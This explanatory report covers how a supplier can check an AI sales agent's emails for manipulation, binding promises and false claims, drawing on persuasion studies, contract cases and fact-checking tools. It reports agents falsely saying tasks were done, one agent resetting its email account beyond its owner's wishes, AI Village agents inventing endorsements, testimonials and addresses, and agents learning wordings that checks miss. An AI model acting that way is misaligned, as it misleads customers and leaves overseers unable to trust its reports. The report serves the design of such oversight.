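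The average gain from tailoring can also be small even when readers respond very differently. Suppose half of a supplier's customers worry about shortages and half distrust sales talk, and the agent can send one of two emails. The figures are invented and give the rise in each customer's readiness to buy, in percentage points.

| Email | Customers who fear shortages | Customers who distrust sales talk | Average |
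|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses the low stock | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| Stresses the test report | 4 | 16 | 10 |

The two emails have the same average effect, but each works four times as well on one group as on the other. An agent that always matched the email to the customer would achieve 16 points. An agent that guessed right only 54 per cent of the time would achieve about 10.5, and its gain over the untailored emails would be close to the one that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The gain from tailoring therefore depends on how much readers differ and on how well the sender can tell them apart and write accordingly.

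This doesn't prove that readers differ so much. The models in the 2025 study often had good information, including each person's explanation of their opinion, so most people may respond to political arguments in much the same way. But even if the stock email persuaded every customer equally, it could still help one and leave another with a unit that doesn't fit his machine.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

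The same question matters more as language models become more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared recent models with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. In a further experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI system by 21.3 pence.

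The AI system's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no connection with how many of the partner's claims were false.

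These results suggest that a filter that looks for suspicious wording would work poorly. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such words did not explain their success. Their messages persuaded people mostly with ordinary factual statements, some true and some false, and a program has to look outside the text to tell which are which.

Readers differed here too, though less than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems kept a significant advantage over human persuaders in 45 of 49 subgroups. The size of that advantage varied with only two of 14 characteristics. It was 8.7 points among people who initially tended to disagree and 3.7 among those who tended to agree, perhaps because those who agreed had less room to move. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. Of those who started out opposed,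 48 per cent ended up on the AI system's side.

Two features of the experiments limit what they imply for Sam. The participants were talking to strangers, whereas he may have bought from the supplier for ten years, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. The conversations also lasted a median of 14 minutes. In the 2025 study, a single 200-word message still had an effect of about seven points, though a conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading hardly matters for a sale, because Sam can place the order within minutes.

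### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative practices, and its wording makes the offence depend partly on a system's effect on people. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists conditions that must all hold: someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it; the system deploys techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive; it does this with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour; and it causes harm or is reasonably likely to.

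The phrase "or the effect" was a late addition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques and systems intended to change behaviour. The final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, and it applies even where nobody intended the harmful change in behaviour. The word "purposefully" still describes the techniques, however, so the law still refers to intention.

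The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines the distortion as an appreciable impairment of people's "ability to make an informed decision". A court that applied this to the email about the last two units would need to know what Sam could have found out and whether the hurry stopped him. It would also have to assess whether the harm was significant, as the Act requires. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions sufficiently important adverse impacts on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. The harm from one overpriced machine would probably be too small, but an agent that pushed hundreds of small firms into purchases they could not afford might cause enough harm to qualify.

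Because likely harm is enough, a supplier can investigate before serious harm occurs. It could send the usual email to a random half of its customers and a version without the time pressure to the rest, then compare how many in each half cancel the order, return the unit or complain.

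## Promises and when a message binds its sender

The email to Sam ends with "we will ship by Friday". Even if the rest of the message is true and puts no unfair pressure on him, he can lose money if no unit leaves by Friday, and the supplier may then have to compensate him. A commitment is an obligation that a message creates for its sender or for the person or firm the sender represents. The same words can create an obligation in one exchange and none in another, which makes it hard for a program to recognise every commitment in the emails of the supplier's agent before Sam can rely on it.

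### How words make a promise

In the 1950s the philosopher J. L. Austin drew attention to sentences that do something rather than describe something. Someone who says "I promise to pay you back" makes a promise by saying it. Philosophers call this a speech act, and Austin distinguished it from the effect the words then have. Persuasion is such an effect, so the agent hasn't persuaded Sam unless he changes his mind, but it can promise him a delivery even if he doubts that the unit will come.

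The same sentence can be a prediction, a promise or a threat, depending on the situation. If a warehouse clerk looks up the usual dispatch times and tells a colleague "we will ship by Friday", he is making a prediction. If a supplier says it to Sam, a customer who has asked for a date because his old machine is failing, it is a promise. If Sam has cancelled the order and the supplier means to send the new machine and bill him anyway, it is a threat.

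John Searle, who developed Austin's theory, listed conditions that an utterance has to meet to be a sincere promise. In simplified form, they apply to Sam's email like this:

| Condition | In Sam's case | Does the text show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker describes something he will do | The supplier will send a unit | Mostly |
| The listener wants it done, and it would not obviously happen anyway | Sam needs a unit this week | No |
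| The speaker intends to do it | Somebody plans to dispatch a unit | No |
| The speaker means the words to put him under an obligation | The supplier accepts that Sam may hold it to the date | Sometimes, as in "we guarantee" |

A threat differs from a promise because the listener doesn't want the thing done, and a prediction differs because the speaker takes on no obligation. A threat can use the word "promise", as when a teacher tells a student, "Hand it in late and I promise I'll fail you." Searle accepted that an insincere promise is still a promise, so a supplier who promises to ship by Friday without meaning to has committed itself.

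Some speech acts also require the speaker to have standing. Austin's examples include naming a ship, which a passer-by cannot do by smashing a bottle against the hull. In the email to Sam, "Maria has approved the discount" reports such an act. Her saying yes counts as approval if she is the head of sales, but not if she is a trainee with no say over prices.

Establishing what a language model intends is no easier when it promises something than when it misleads someone. But contract law has a way to deal with promises without establishing intent.

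### The reasonable person in the reader's position

In Canada, England and the United States, a contract generally needs an offer, an acceptance, an intention to create a legal relationship, and consideration, meaning each side gives something of value. Courts use an objective test to decide whether the parties agreed. In *South West Terminal Ltd. v Achter Land & Cattle Ltd* (2023), Justice Keene of the King's Bench for Saskatchewan applied this test by asking how each party's conduct would appear to a reasonable person in the other party's position, not what either party privately had in mind.

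The test therefore doesn't require anyone to find out what a language model intends. But it requires more context than the FTC's test for advertisements, which uses a typical member of the audience, because the reasonable person here knows what the two parties have said to each other before and how they have behaved. If the supplier has given Sam a Friday date five times and met it each time, Sam can fairly treat the next one as firm, though probably not if both of them have always treated such dates as estimates.

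Sam has not ordered anything yet, so the promise to ship is probably not binding when he receives it. Once he replies "I'll take one", he has agreed to pay, and a court could well treat the Friday date as part of the bargain. Even without a bargain, American courts sometimes enforce a promise if the recipient reasonably relied on it, meaning he acted on it, and would otherwise suffer an injustice. For example, Sam might rely on the promise by sending back his rented machine on Thursday because he expects the new one.

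A supplier can often be held to a delivery date that a human agent promised without its permission. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent can bind its principal, the person or firm it acts for, if it reasonably appears to have the power to do so. The principal's own conduct must create that appearance, so a stranger can't gain the power by claiming it. For example, a supplier that gives a salesman a company email address, a job title and a price list makes him look able to agree a sale. If his manager has privately forbidden him to promise delivery dates, a customer who doesn't know this can usually still hold the supplier to a date he promises.

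An AI agent is not a legal person. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the American law firm Proskauer, warns that the industry's use of the word "agent" does not make these programs agents in the legal sense. Apparent authority therefore applies to them by analogy at most. The analogy is still useful because a customer sees the same company address and signature whether a person or a program wrote the email.

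A reader may have trouble judging the sender's standing from those signs. In *AI hallucinations and the dilemma of false or misleading information*, Miller (2026), a business reporter, describes sending questions to the company behind a cryptocurrency game. A detailed answer arrived in under ten seconds from "Alex Rivera", who signed as the company's community liaison. When Miller asked whether this was a bot, "Alex" replied, again within ten seconds, that a human team member had written the answer. Nobody answered the phone number, and the manager's email address did not work. Miller had already quoted "Alex" as the company's spokesperson. She became suspicious because of the speed of the reply, which could not be seen in its text.

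### A thumbs-up for 87 tonnes of flax

The Saskatchewan case concerned a very short message. Chris Achter ran a farming company, and Kent Mickleborough bought grain for South West Terminal. The two companies had made some fifteen to twenty contracts over the years, and during the pandemic the men began making them by text message. Mickleborough would agree a price and quantity with Achter, sign a printed contract, and text him a photograph of the front page with a request to confirm the terms. Three times in 2020 Achter did so, answering "Looks good", "Ok" and "Yup". Each time he delivered the grain and South West Terminal paid him.

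In March 2021 Mickleborough texted his current flax prices to a number of farmers. The courts treated that message as an invitation to treat, which invites people to negotiate, and not as an offer they could accept. He then spoke to Achter by phone and texted him a photograph of a contract for 87 tonnes at $17 a bushel, with the words "Please confirm flax contract". Achter replied with a thumbs-up emoji.

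His flax crop failed. In November he told Mickleborough that his company was not bound, because he had not signed the contract, and he delivered nothing. By the end of that month the market price had risen to $41 a bushel. South West Terminal sued for the difference between the two prices, which per tonne were $1,614.09 and $669.26:

87 × ($1,614.09 − $669.26) = $82,200.21

Achter argued that the emoji meant only that he had received the contract. He had expected to see the full terms later, including a clause that would release him if the crop failed. But he admitted he had never mentioned such a clause to Mickleborough. Keene held that Achter's private understanding of the emoji was irrelevant, and that an informed bystander would have taken it as acceptance.

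The facts that persuaded the judge were all outside the message. Achter had accepted earlier contracts with equally curt replies. Achter and Mickleborough had apparently agreed on a deal by phone minutes before. During the growing season, Achter did not contact South West Terminal about the contract, apart from a brief discussion in September about a possible crop failure. The same background filled gaps in the terms. The form gave the delivery date as "Nov" without a year, which the judge thought could only mean November 2021. Mickleborough had not photographed the conditions on the back of the form, but Achter had seen them many times.

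Achter lost his appeal in December 2024. In *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v South West Terminal Ltd* (2024), Chief Justice Leurer of the Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan wrote that Keene would have been wrong to hold that a thumbs-up always means "I agree". He compared the emoji to a written "X", which can be a signature, a sign of disagreement or a mark made to test a pen. One of the three appeal judges dissented, but only about whether the emoji was also a signature, which a provincial statute normally requires before a court can enforce a sale of goods worth $50 or more. All four judges who considered whether the parties had made a contract found that they had. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal in July 2025 (*Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd*, 2025).

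A text-only check of Achter's reply would have covered just one symbol. If he had never dealt with Mickleborough before and always signed on paper, the same symbol would probably have meant "got it, thanks". Leurer's general point also applies to sentences. He cited an earlier Supreme Court ruling that words alone have no "immutable or absolute meaning".

### A bereavement fare

A firm can owe money for what its program writes even when nobody argues that the program made a contract, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought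 a ticket to Toronto the same day and a return ticket five days later, then applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong separate from breach of contract. Moffatt had to establish five things:

1. Air Canada owed a duty of care. The tribunal found one in the relationship between a service provider and a customer.
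2. The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading. Air Canada's own page on bereavement travel contradicted it, and an employee had admitted by email that the chatbot's words were misleading.
3. Air Canada had been careless. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. The chatbot's reply contained a link to the correct page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another.
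5. The reliance caused a loss. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website. He awarded $650.88, the difference between the fare Moffatt had paid and the reduced fare, plus interest and fees. Air Canada also relied on the conditions in its tariff, but that defence failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy.

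The chatbot's answer reads like competent customer service, and it would have been correct under a different refund policy. A program with access to the policy page could have caught the error. Reliance is harder to check because it depends on the customer. A travel agent who knew Air Canada's rules well would probably have lost the same claim, because they would not have relied on the answer. The decision also means that a supplier who checks an agent's emails only for promises could miss other statements that create liability. If the agent carelessly writes "only two units are left" and Sam turns down a cheaper offer because of it, he might have a claim of this kind, although the sentence promises nothing. The ruling carries limited weight in other courts because it is a small-claims decision. It also leaves open what reasonable care for a modern language model would involve, because Air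 Canada provided no evidence about how its chatbot worked.

### Contracts that no person has read

Before language models existed, American law had dealt with most of the objection a supplier may raise that nobody on its staff saw the email to Sam. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, according to Proskauer. The act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review.

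Under Section 14 of the Act, as enacted in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one. The ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms (Alabama Code, 2026). The supplier therefore cannot escape a contract merely because a program wrote the email, but the objective test still determines what "by Friday" commits the supplier to.

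According to an official comment on section 14, the missing human intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". Proskauer points out that the programmer and the user may want different things. A developer could build a shopping agent that favours the developer's business partners over better offers, and it is unclear whose intention a court should then look to. A program can also make an ordinary mistake, as in one of the firm's examples, where a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the program orders 101 two-packs. Another section of the Act covers some errors, with remedies that depend partly on whether the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching them. Where that section does not apply, courts use general doctrines such as the law of mistake.

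The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer set of rules in July 2024 to support automation in international contracts, including through AI (UN Information Service, 2024). UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) sets out these rules and includes the resolution that the General Assembly passed on them that December. A model law is a template and has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

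Like section 14, UNCITRAL's text protects contracts that no person reviewed, and it expressly includes systems that do not always produce the same output from the same input. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action an automated message is, they follow it. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who uses the system to perform it, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Under these rules, a supplier could not disown the promise to Sam by showing that it had never expected its agent to write one.

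Under an optional article, Sam could not rely on the agent's action if the supplier could not reasonably have expected it and Sam knew, or should have known, that the supplier did not expect it. Suppose the P40 normally costs £4,000 and the agent offers it for £4. Sam has bought from this supplier for ten years, so he should realise that something has gone wrong. If the offer were £3,200, the answer might depend on whether the supplier holds clearance sales and whether Sam knows about them. A promise to ship by Friday would hardly ever meet this test, because it would not look odd to a customer.

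Guidance specific to AI agents is still being developed. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model rules, adopted principles on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could put into their own agreements. The institute had not yet approved the May 2026 draft.

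### Checking for promises step by step

No program can tell from the text alone whether an email binds the supplier. But a promise is easier to check than harm in general, because it usually concerns an identifiable action, and the supplier's own systems hold much of the evidence about whether that action is permitted and possible.

Searching for words such as "will", "promise" and "guarantee" is a quick way to look for sentences that commit the sender, but it flags "the office will close at five" and misses "consider it done". A language model can do better if it is asked a question such as "Could this customer reasonably take any sentence as an undertaking by the supplier?" It needs the earlier correspondence to answer, since "Yup" can commit a farmer to a whole harvest. In the email to Sam, the model should pick out both "we will ship by Friday" and "Maria has approved the discount", which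 describes a past event but entitles Sam to expect the lower price.

**Extract the terms.** The program turns each commitment into a record of who will do what, how much of it and by when:

```json
{
  "who": "supplier",
  "to_whom": "Sam",
  "what": "dispatch P40",
  "how_many": null,
  "by_when": "Friday 9 October",
  "condition": "Sam places an order"
}
```

The body of the email provides only "ship", "we", "Sam" and "Friday". The model number comes from the attached quote, and the date of that Friday from the day the email was sent. The quantity is empty because Sam hasn't ordered, so the program should treat it as anything up to two. To the warehouse, "ship" means the unit leaves on Friday, but a customer may think it means the unit arrives on Friday. The objective test favours the meaning a reasonable person in Sam's position would take from the word, so the program should store that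 meaning.

The supplier writes down what the agent may promise, such as dispatch dates for goods in stock and discounts of up to 5 per cent, and code compares the numbers in each email with these limits. The limits are the agent's actual authority, but Sam cannot see them. The promises he can hold the supplier to depend more on the authority the agent appears to have. An email that exceeds the limits may therefore still bind the supplier, so the check has to stop it before it is sent.

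The limits should also cover what the agent can do. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing several agents that had their own email accounts. One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret, and Ash agreed. Ash later revealed that the secret existed, and the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After more pressure, and with the researcher's approval, it reset its local email account and lost access to its mail. The owner had never agreed to the promise, and he lost more from Ash's attempt to keep it than he would have from a refusal.

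Each promise should require a matching record. For the discount, this is Maria's entry in the approvals system. For the delivery, it is a record of a unit in stock and a place on a van that leaves by Friday. The record has to come from those systems and not from the agent, because Shapira and colleagues saw several cases in which agents reported a task as complete when the state of the computer showed it was not. Their study was designed to find failures, so it doesn't measure how common such reports are.

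A lookup is not enough when stock is short. Suppose the agent writes to ten customers within a minute about the last two units. Every lookup shows two in stock, so the program releases all ten emails. If each customer orders one unit, the supplier has to break eight promises. The program should instead reserve a unit and a place on the van for Sam before it releases his email, then free them if he doesn't order within a set time. The van could still fail to leave on Thursday, but a reservation gives the supplier a good chance of keeping its promise.

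If the terms exceed the limits or a record is missing, the program holds the email until a person approves it or a new draft replaces it. The program lets the email to Sam through if Maria has approved the discount and a van has room, but holds the same email if she has never heard of the discount, even though the promise to ship is sound.

### How errors add up

A mistake in any of these steps can let a bad promise through or hold back a good one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent writes 1,000 emails. Of these, 200 contain a promise, and 20 of those promises exceed the agent's authority or lack a record. The program recognises 95 per cent of the emails with a promise but also flags 5 per cent of those without one. It extracts the terms correctly 90 per cent of the time, and half of the promises it misreads match some record by chance.

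| Emails | Number | Held | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported promise | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Supported promise | 180 | 9 | 171 |
| No promise | 800 | 40 | 760 |

The program stops 18 of the 20 unsupported promises, but it also holds 49 emails that were fine, most of which contain no promise. Emails without promises are so common that even a low rate of false alarms among them causes more delays than all the misread promises. A supplier could reduce delays most by checking again whether each flagged sentence commits it to something.

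Real rates depend heavily on which emails the supplier tests. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues built to find manipulative cues did far better on clear examples than on hard ones. A test for promises could therefore mislead if most of its sentences were as clear as "we will ship by Friday". It should include short replies from real threads, and the people who label them should see the earlier messages so they don't have to guess what the sender of a "Yup" agreed to.

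The misses are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A program will tend to miss indirect promises, and if it misses a wording once, it will probably miss it every time the agent uses it. As with other proxies for harm, an agent could learn to prefer the wordings that the program misses.

### Vague replies, silence and disclaimers

Suppose Sam writes, "I have an inspection on Friday. Can you get a P40 to me before then?" and the supplier's agent answers, "Leave it with me." The reply states no action, quantity or date, so a program that reads only the body has nothing to extract. Sam's question supplies all three, but the program still has to determine what the agent has promised. Sam may take the reply to mean that the unit is coming or only that somebody will look into it. If the supplier has used the phrase before and delivered each time, a court could treat it much as Keene treated "Looks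 good". If Sam had asked whether the P40 fits his machine, the same words would commit the supplier only to finding out. The program should therefore store both readings and release the reply only if the supplier can meet the more demanding one.

Silence is harder for a gatekeeper to check, because a gatekeeper inspects outgoing tool calls and silence produces none. Suppose Sam writes, "Please send one by Friday. I'll assume that's fine unless I hear from you." Courts do not usually treat silence as acceptance, and Sam cannot change that by announcing that silence will count as a yes. The King's Bench for Saskatchewan distinguished an earlier grain case from Achter's. In the earlier case, a buyer was still waiting to hear from a seller after a phone call. The judge found no contract and thought the buyer should have asked what was happening.

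Past dealings can change this result. If the supplier has filled Sam's last ten orders without ever confirming them, he has good reason to treat silence as acceptance. The supplier also can't easily claim that it missed his email. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an email normally counts as received once it reaches a system that the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody knows it has arrived. Receipt is not acceptance, but it starts Sam's wait for an answer. The supplier therefore needs a program that lists incoming requests, notes any deadlines they set, and alerts someone when one approaches without a reply.

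English courts usually take the phrase "subject to contract" to mean that neither side is bound until both have signed a formal agreement. But they can also find that the parties dropped this condition through their later conduct, for instance if Sam pays and the supplier starts to deliver with no formal agreement in place. A program that searches for the phrase would therefore also need a record of what the parties did later before it could pass "we will ship by Friday, subject to contract". In his first reply by text, Achter wrote "Looks good" and also that he couldn't work out how to sign on his new phone, which similarly suggests that a signature was still to come. He delivered the grain anyway, and by the time of the appeal he no longer disputed that he had made a contract.

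Even a disclaimer that prevents a contract may not protect the supplier from a claim for careless misstatement. Moffatt won without showing that the chatbot's answer was part of any contract. If the agent writes that a van has room on Friday when every van is full, Sam may rely on this and hire a crane for that day. "Subject to contract" means that the supplier has not yet agreed to sell, but it gives Sam no reason to doubt the email's statement about the van.

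## Checking factual claims and named entities

Besides the promise to ship, Sam's email makes two statements that a program can compare with the supplier's records: that two units are left at this price, and that Maria has approved the discount. Most methods for making such comparisons come from research on catching false statements in chatbots' long answers.

### Splitting the email into claims

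The usual approach is to split a text into simple claims, look for evidence on each one, and judge the claims separately. FActScore (2023) was an early system of this kind. SAFE (2024) extended FActScore's instructions for splitting text and added a step that rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, a newer method from Microsoft Research. For each sentence, a language model keeps only the parts that can be verified, then checks them for ambiguity. If the surrounding text would not lead most readers to the same interpretation, Claimify sets the sentence aside. Otherwise, it rewrites the sentence as one or more claims that make sense on their own.

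For the email to Sam, the result might look like this:

| Words in the email | Claim that stands alone | Source of the added words |
|---|---|---|
| "only two units are left at this price" | On 6 October, the supplier has two P40s left at the price in Sam's quote | The email's date and the attached quote |
| "Maria has approved the discount" | Maria Ortiz, the head of sales, has approved the discount in Sam's quote | The staff directory and the quote |
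| "we will ship by Friday" | None, because this is a promise and needs the check for commitments | |

The added words all come from outside the body of the email, so the check no longer uses the text alone. The list of claims leaves out "only", the word that adds the most pressure, because no record shows whether two is a small number. A program that works from the list therefore doesn't receive that word.

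"At this price" is ambiguous. The supplier may have only two units, or it may have forty and be selling only two at a discount. If the quote doesn't make clear which is true, Claimify would set the sentence aside, which is reasonable when fact-checking an encyclopedia article. A gatekeeper that did the same would let the sentence reach Sam unchecked. The gatekeeper should instead hold the email or ask the agent to write something clearer.

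Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other methods on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot:

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details captured | Claims whose verdict changed when the missing context was added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |

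Claimify rarely invented a claim, but it missed about one verifiable detail in eight. DnD missed fewer but turned about four in five unverifiable details, such as opinions, into claims.

The last column shows how often a claim had lost context that mattered. In one of the paper's examples, "John Smith supports government regulations" comes from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A search might find that he opposes regulation of some other industry, and a program would then wrongly mark the claim as false. Some verdicts may instead have changed because the researchers searched separately for the short and full versions of each claim, and the two searches could return different pages.

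These rates are only a rough guide to what a supplier should expect. Metropolitansky and Larson designed both Claimify and the test, and a 2024 language model did the splitting and most of the scoring. Current models probably do better. But emails depend more on earlier messages than Copilot's answers do, so they are harder to split.

### Comparing each claim with a record

To find evidence, SAFE has a language model write five Google queries per claim and collects the top three results for each query. Information about the supplier's warehouse isn't on the web, so a program that checks Sam's email has to query the supplier's own systems. It can check quantities against the stock database, discounts against the approvals system, and claims about what Sam has bought against the order history.

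Once the program has the right record, comparing the email with it is simple, but the result can still be wrong. A stock figure from nine in the morning may be out of date by noon. The database may show two units when the supplier has already reserved one for another customer. And if a clerk miscounted, the program will confirm a false claim that matches the record.

In each comparison, the record supports the claim, contradicts it, or doesn't exist. A missing record is hard to interpret. If the approvals system has no entry for Sam's discount, the agent may have invented the approval, or Maria may have given it over the phone. A gatekeeper that treats missing records as failures will hold some true emails, though it also gives people a reason to record their approvals.

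The program then has to combine the results. The share of claims that the records support is a useful score for comparing two models but a poor rule for releasing an email. A message with nine true claims and a false price scores 90 per cent, and the price may be the one claim Sam acts on. It is safer to hold the email if any claim fails.

### Ten claims in one message

Under this rule, small error rates matter more in longer emails. Suppose each verdict is right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten verdicts on a ten-claim email are right is

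0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.82

so nearly one such email in five gets at least one wrong verdict. For the two claims in Sam's email, the chance that both verdicts are right is about 0.96.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since one outdated stock table can make several verdicts wrong at once. However the errors are related, the share of emails with all ten verdicts right lies between 80 per cent (if no two errors ever occur in the same email) and 98 per cent (if the errors always occur together).

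The consequences depend on which claim the program gets wrong. If all ten claims are true, an error delays a good email. If one is false, the email gets through only if the program misses that claim and wrongly rejects none of the others. The program can miss a claim in two ways: it may never extract it, or it may extract it and misjudge it. With Claimify's capture rate on the Copilot answers, the chance of catching a false detail is

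0.876 × 0.98 ≈ 0.86

so about 14 per cent of false details would escape. Perfect verdicts would reduce this only to 12.4 per cent. A supplier with these error rates should therefore work on extraction before it pays for a better judge.

### The AI Village emails

The AI Village is a long-running project in which language-model agents, each with its own computer and internet access, pursue open-ended goals and talk in a group chat. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes two weeks in 2025 when four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained factual errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

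Some of the emails promoted a tool that helps people find out whether they qualify for benefits. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered, and it declined in separate replies to two agents. One of these agents reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the others that the charity had "validated" it. The claim grew over tens of emails, until another agent wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally". Other emails cited invented users and testimonials to promote a daily puzzle game.

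A record lookup would have treated the reported errors like this:

| Claim in the emails | Where to look | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Heifer had validated, adopted or deployed the tool | Heifer's two replies | Contradicted |
| Heifer had tested how fast the tool loads | The agents' activity logs | Contradicted, because another agent ran the test |
| One or two more charities were adopting the tool | The agents' inboxes | No record |
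| Teachers used the game as a daily warm-up, and healthcare organisations had deployed it | Inboxes and usage data | No record |
| Teachers had praised the game | Inboxes | No record |
| The game had a certain number of users | The game's usage data | Contradicted, if the game collected any |
| The agent had followed a games channel "for years" | The date the agent started running | Contradicted |

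A check that blocked only claims that records contradict would have caught the false endorsements from Heifer but missed much of the rest. It would also have to block claims that no record supports to stop the invented charities and teachers. Comparing recipients with a contact list would have caught the invented addresses, which can pass a schema check.

The result also depends on which records the program searches. The memory file of one agent, Claude Opus 4.1, contained both Heifer's refusal and the other agent's claim of "social proof". A program that searched the agents' notes could have found support for the false claim, so it needed to check Heifer's actual replies.

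Tekofsky gives examples but doesn't count each type of error, so we cannot calculate what share of the emails a lookup would have stopped. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, while GPT-5 sent seven that contained inventions like those of the Claude models. All of these models are now old, but the way their accuracy changed over time may still matter. Most of the agents began the games emails fairly accurately and drifted into making things up after five to ten messages. A supplier that tests an agent on only its first few emails could miss this.

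### Testing claims against written rules

Checking some claims takes more than one record. Suppose the agent writes to Sam, "You can return the P40 free of charge, because it arrived only last week." Whether this is true depends on the supplier's returns policy, which may have a dozen clauses.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a check for such claims called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules, and people can review and correct them. One rule for the supplier might be:

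```
(=> (and isUnused (<= daysSinceDelivery 30)) freeReturn)
```

The arrow means "if ... then", so the rule grants a free return if the machine is unused and arrived no more than thirty days ago. When the agent writes an email, language models translate each claim into a premise *P* and a conclusion *C*. Here, *P* is that seven days have passed since delivery, and *C* is that Sam gets a free return. A solver, which is a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, then compares them with the policy's rules, *M*:

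- The claim is valid if *M* and *P* together imply *C*.
- It is invalid if *M* and *P* together imply that *C* is false.
- It is "satisfiable" if they imply neither.

The claim about Sam's return is satisfiable, because the email doesn't state whether he has used the machine. The solver can give the agent one case in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, and the agent can then add the missing condition.

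This works best where rules interact. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season. Her ticket costs $35.75 with the senior discount and tax, but the park also sells $15 of credit for $9. Using the credit reduces her discount but still lowers her total to about $35.34. The solver found this option, while two Claude models answered that she couldn't afford the visit.

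### Amazon's accuracy claim

AWS's release announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

In the main test by An and colleagues, only one of the system's scores is that high: 99.4 per cent for what they call soundness, defined as

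soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

This differs from accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, which was 42.4 per cent. The test had 1,689 decisions, 1,131 of them on correct answers and 558 on answers that the check should not approve. Here are the results for Amazon's system and several alternatives:

| Method | Bad answers approved | Correct answers not approved | Accuracy |
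|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 1.8% | 85.1% | 42.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 4.8% | 72.0% | 50.2% |
| One language-model judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking) | 8.8% | 45.0% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which tests whether repeated answers agree | 21.1% | 13.7% | 83.8% |
| RefChecker, which extracts claims and compares them with a reference | 24.6% | 24.0% | 75.8% |
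| MiniCheck, which checks claims against a document | 34.9% | 15.6% | 78.0% |

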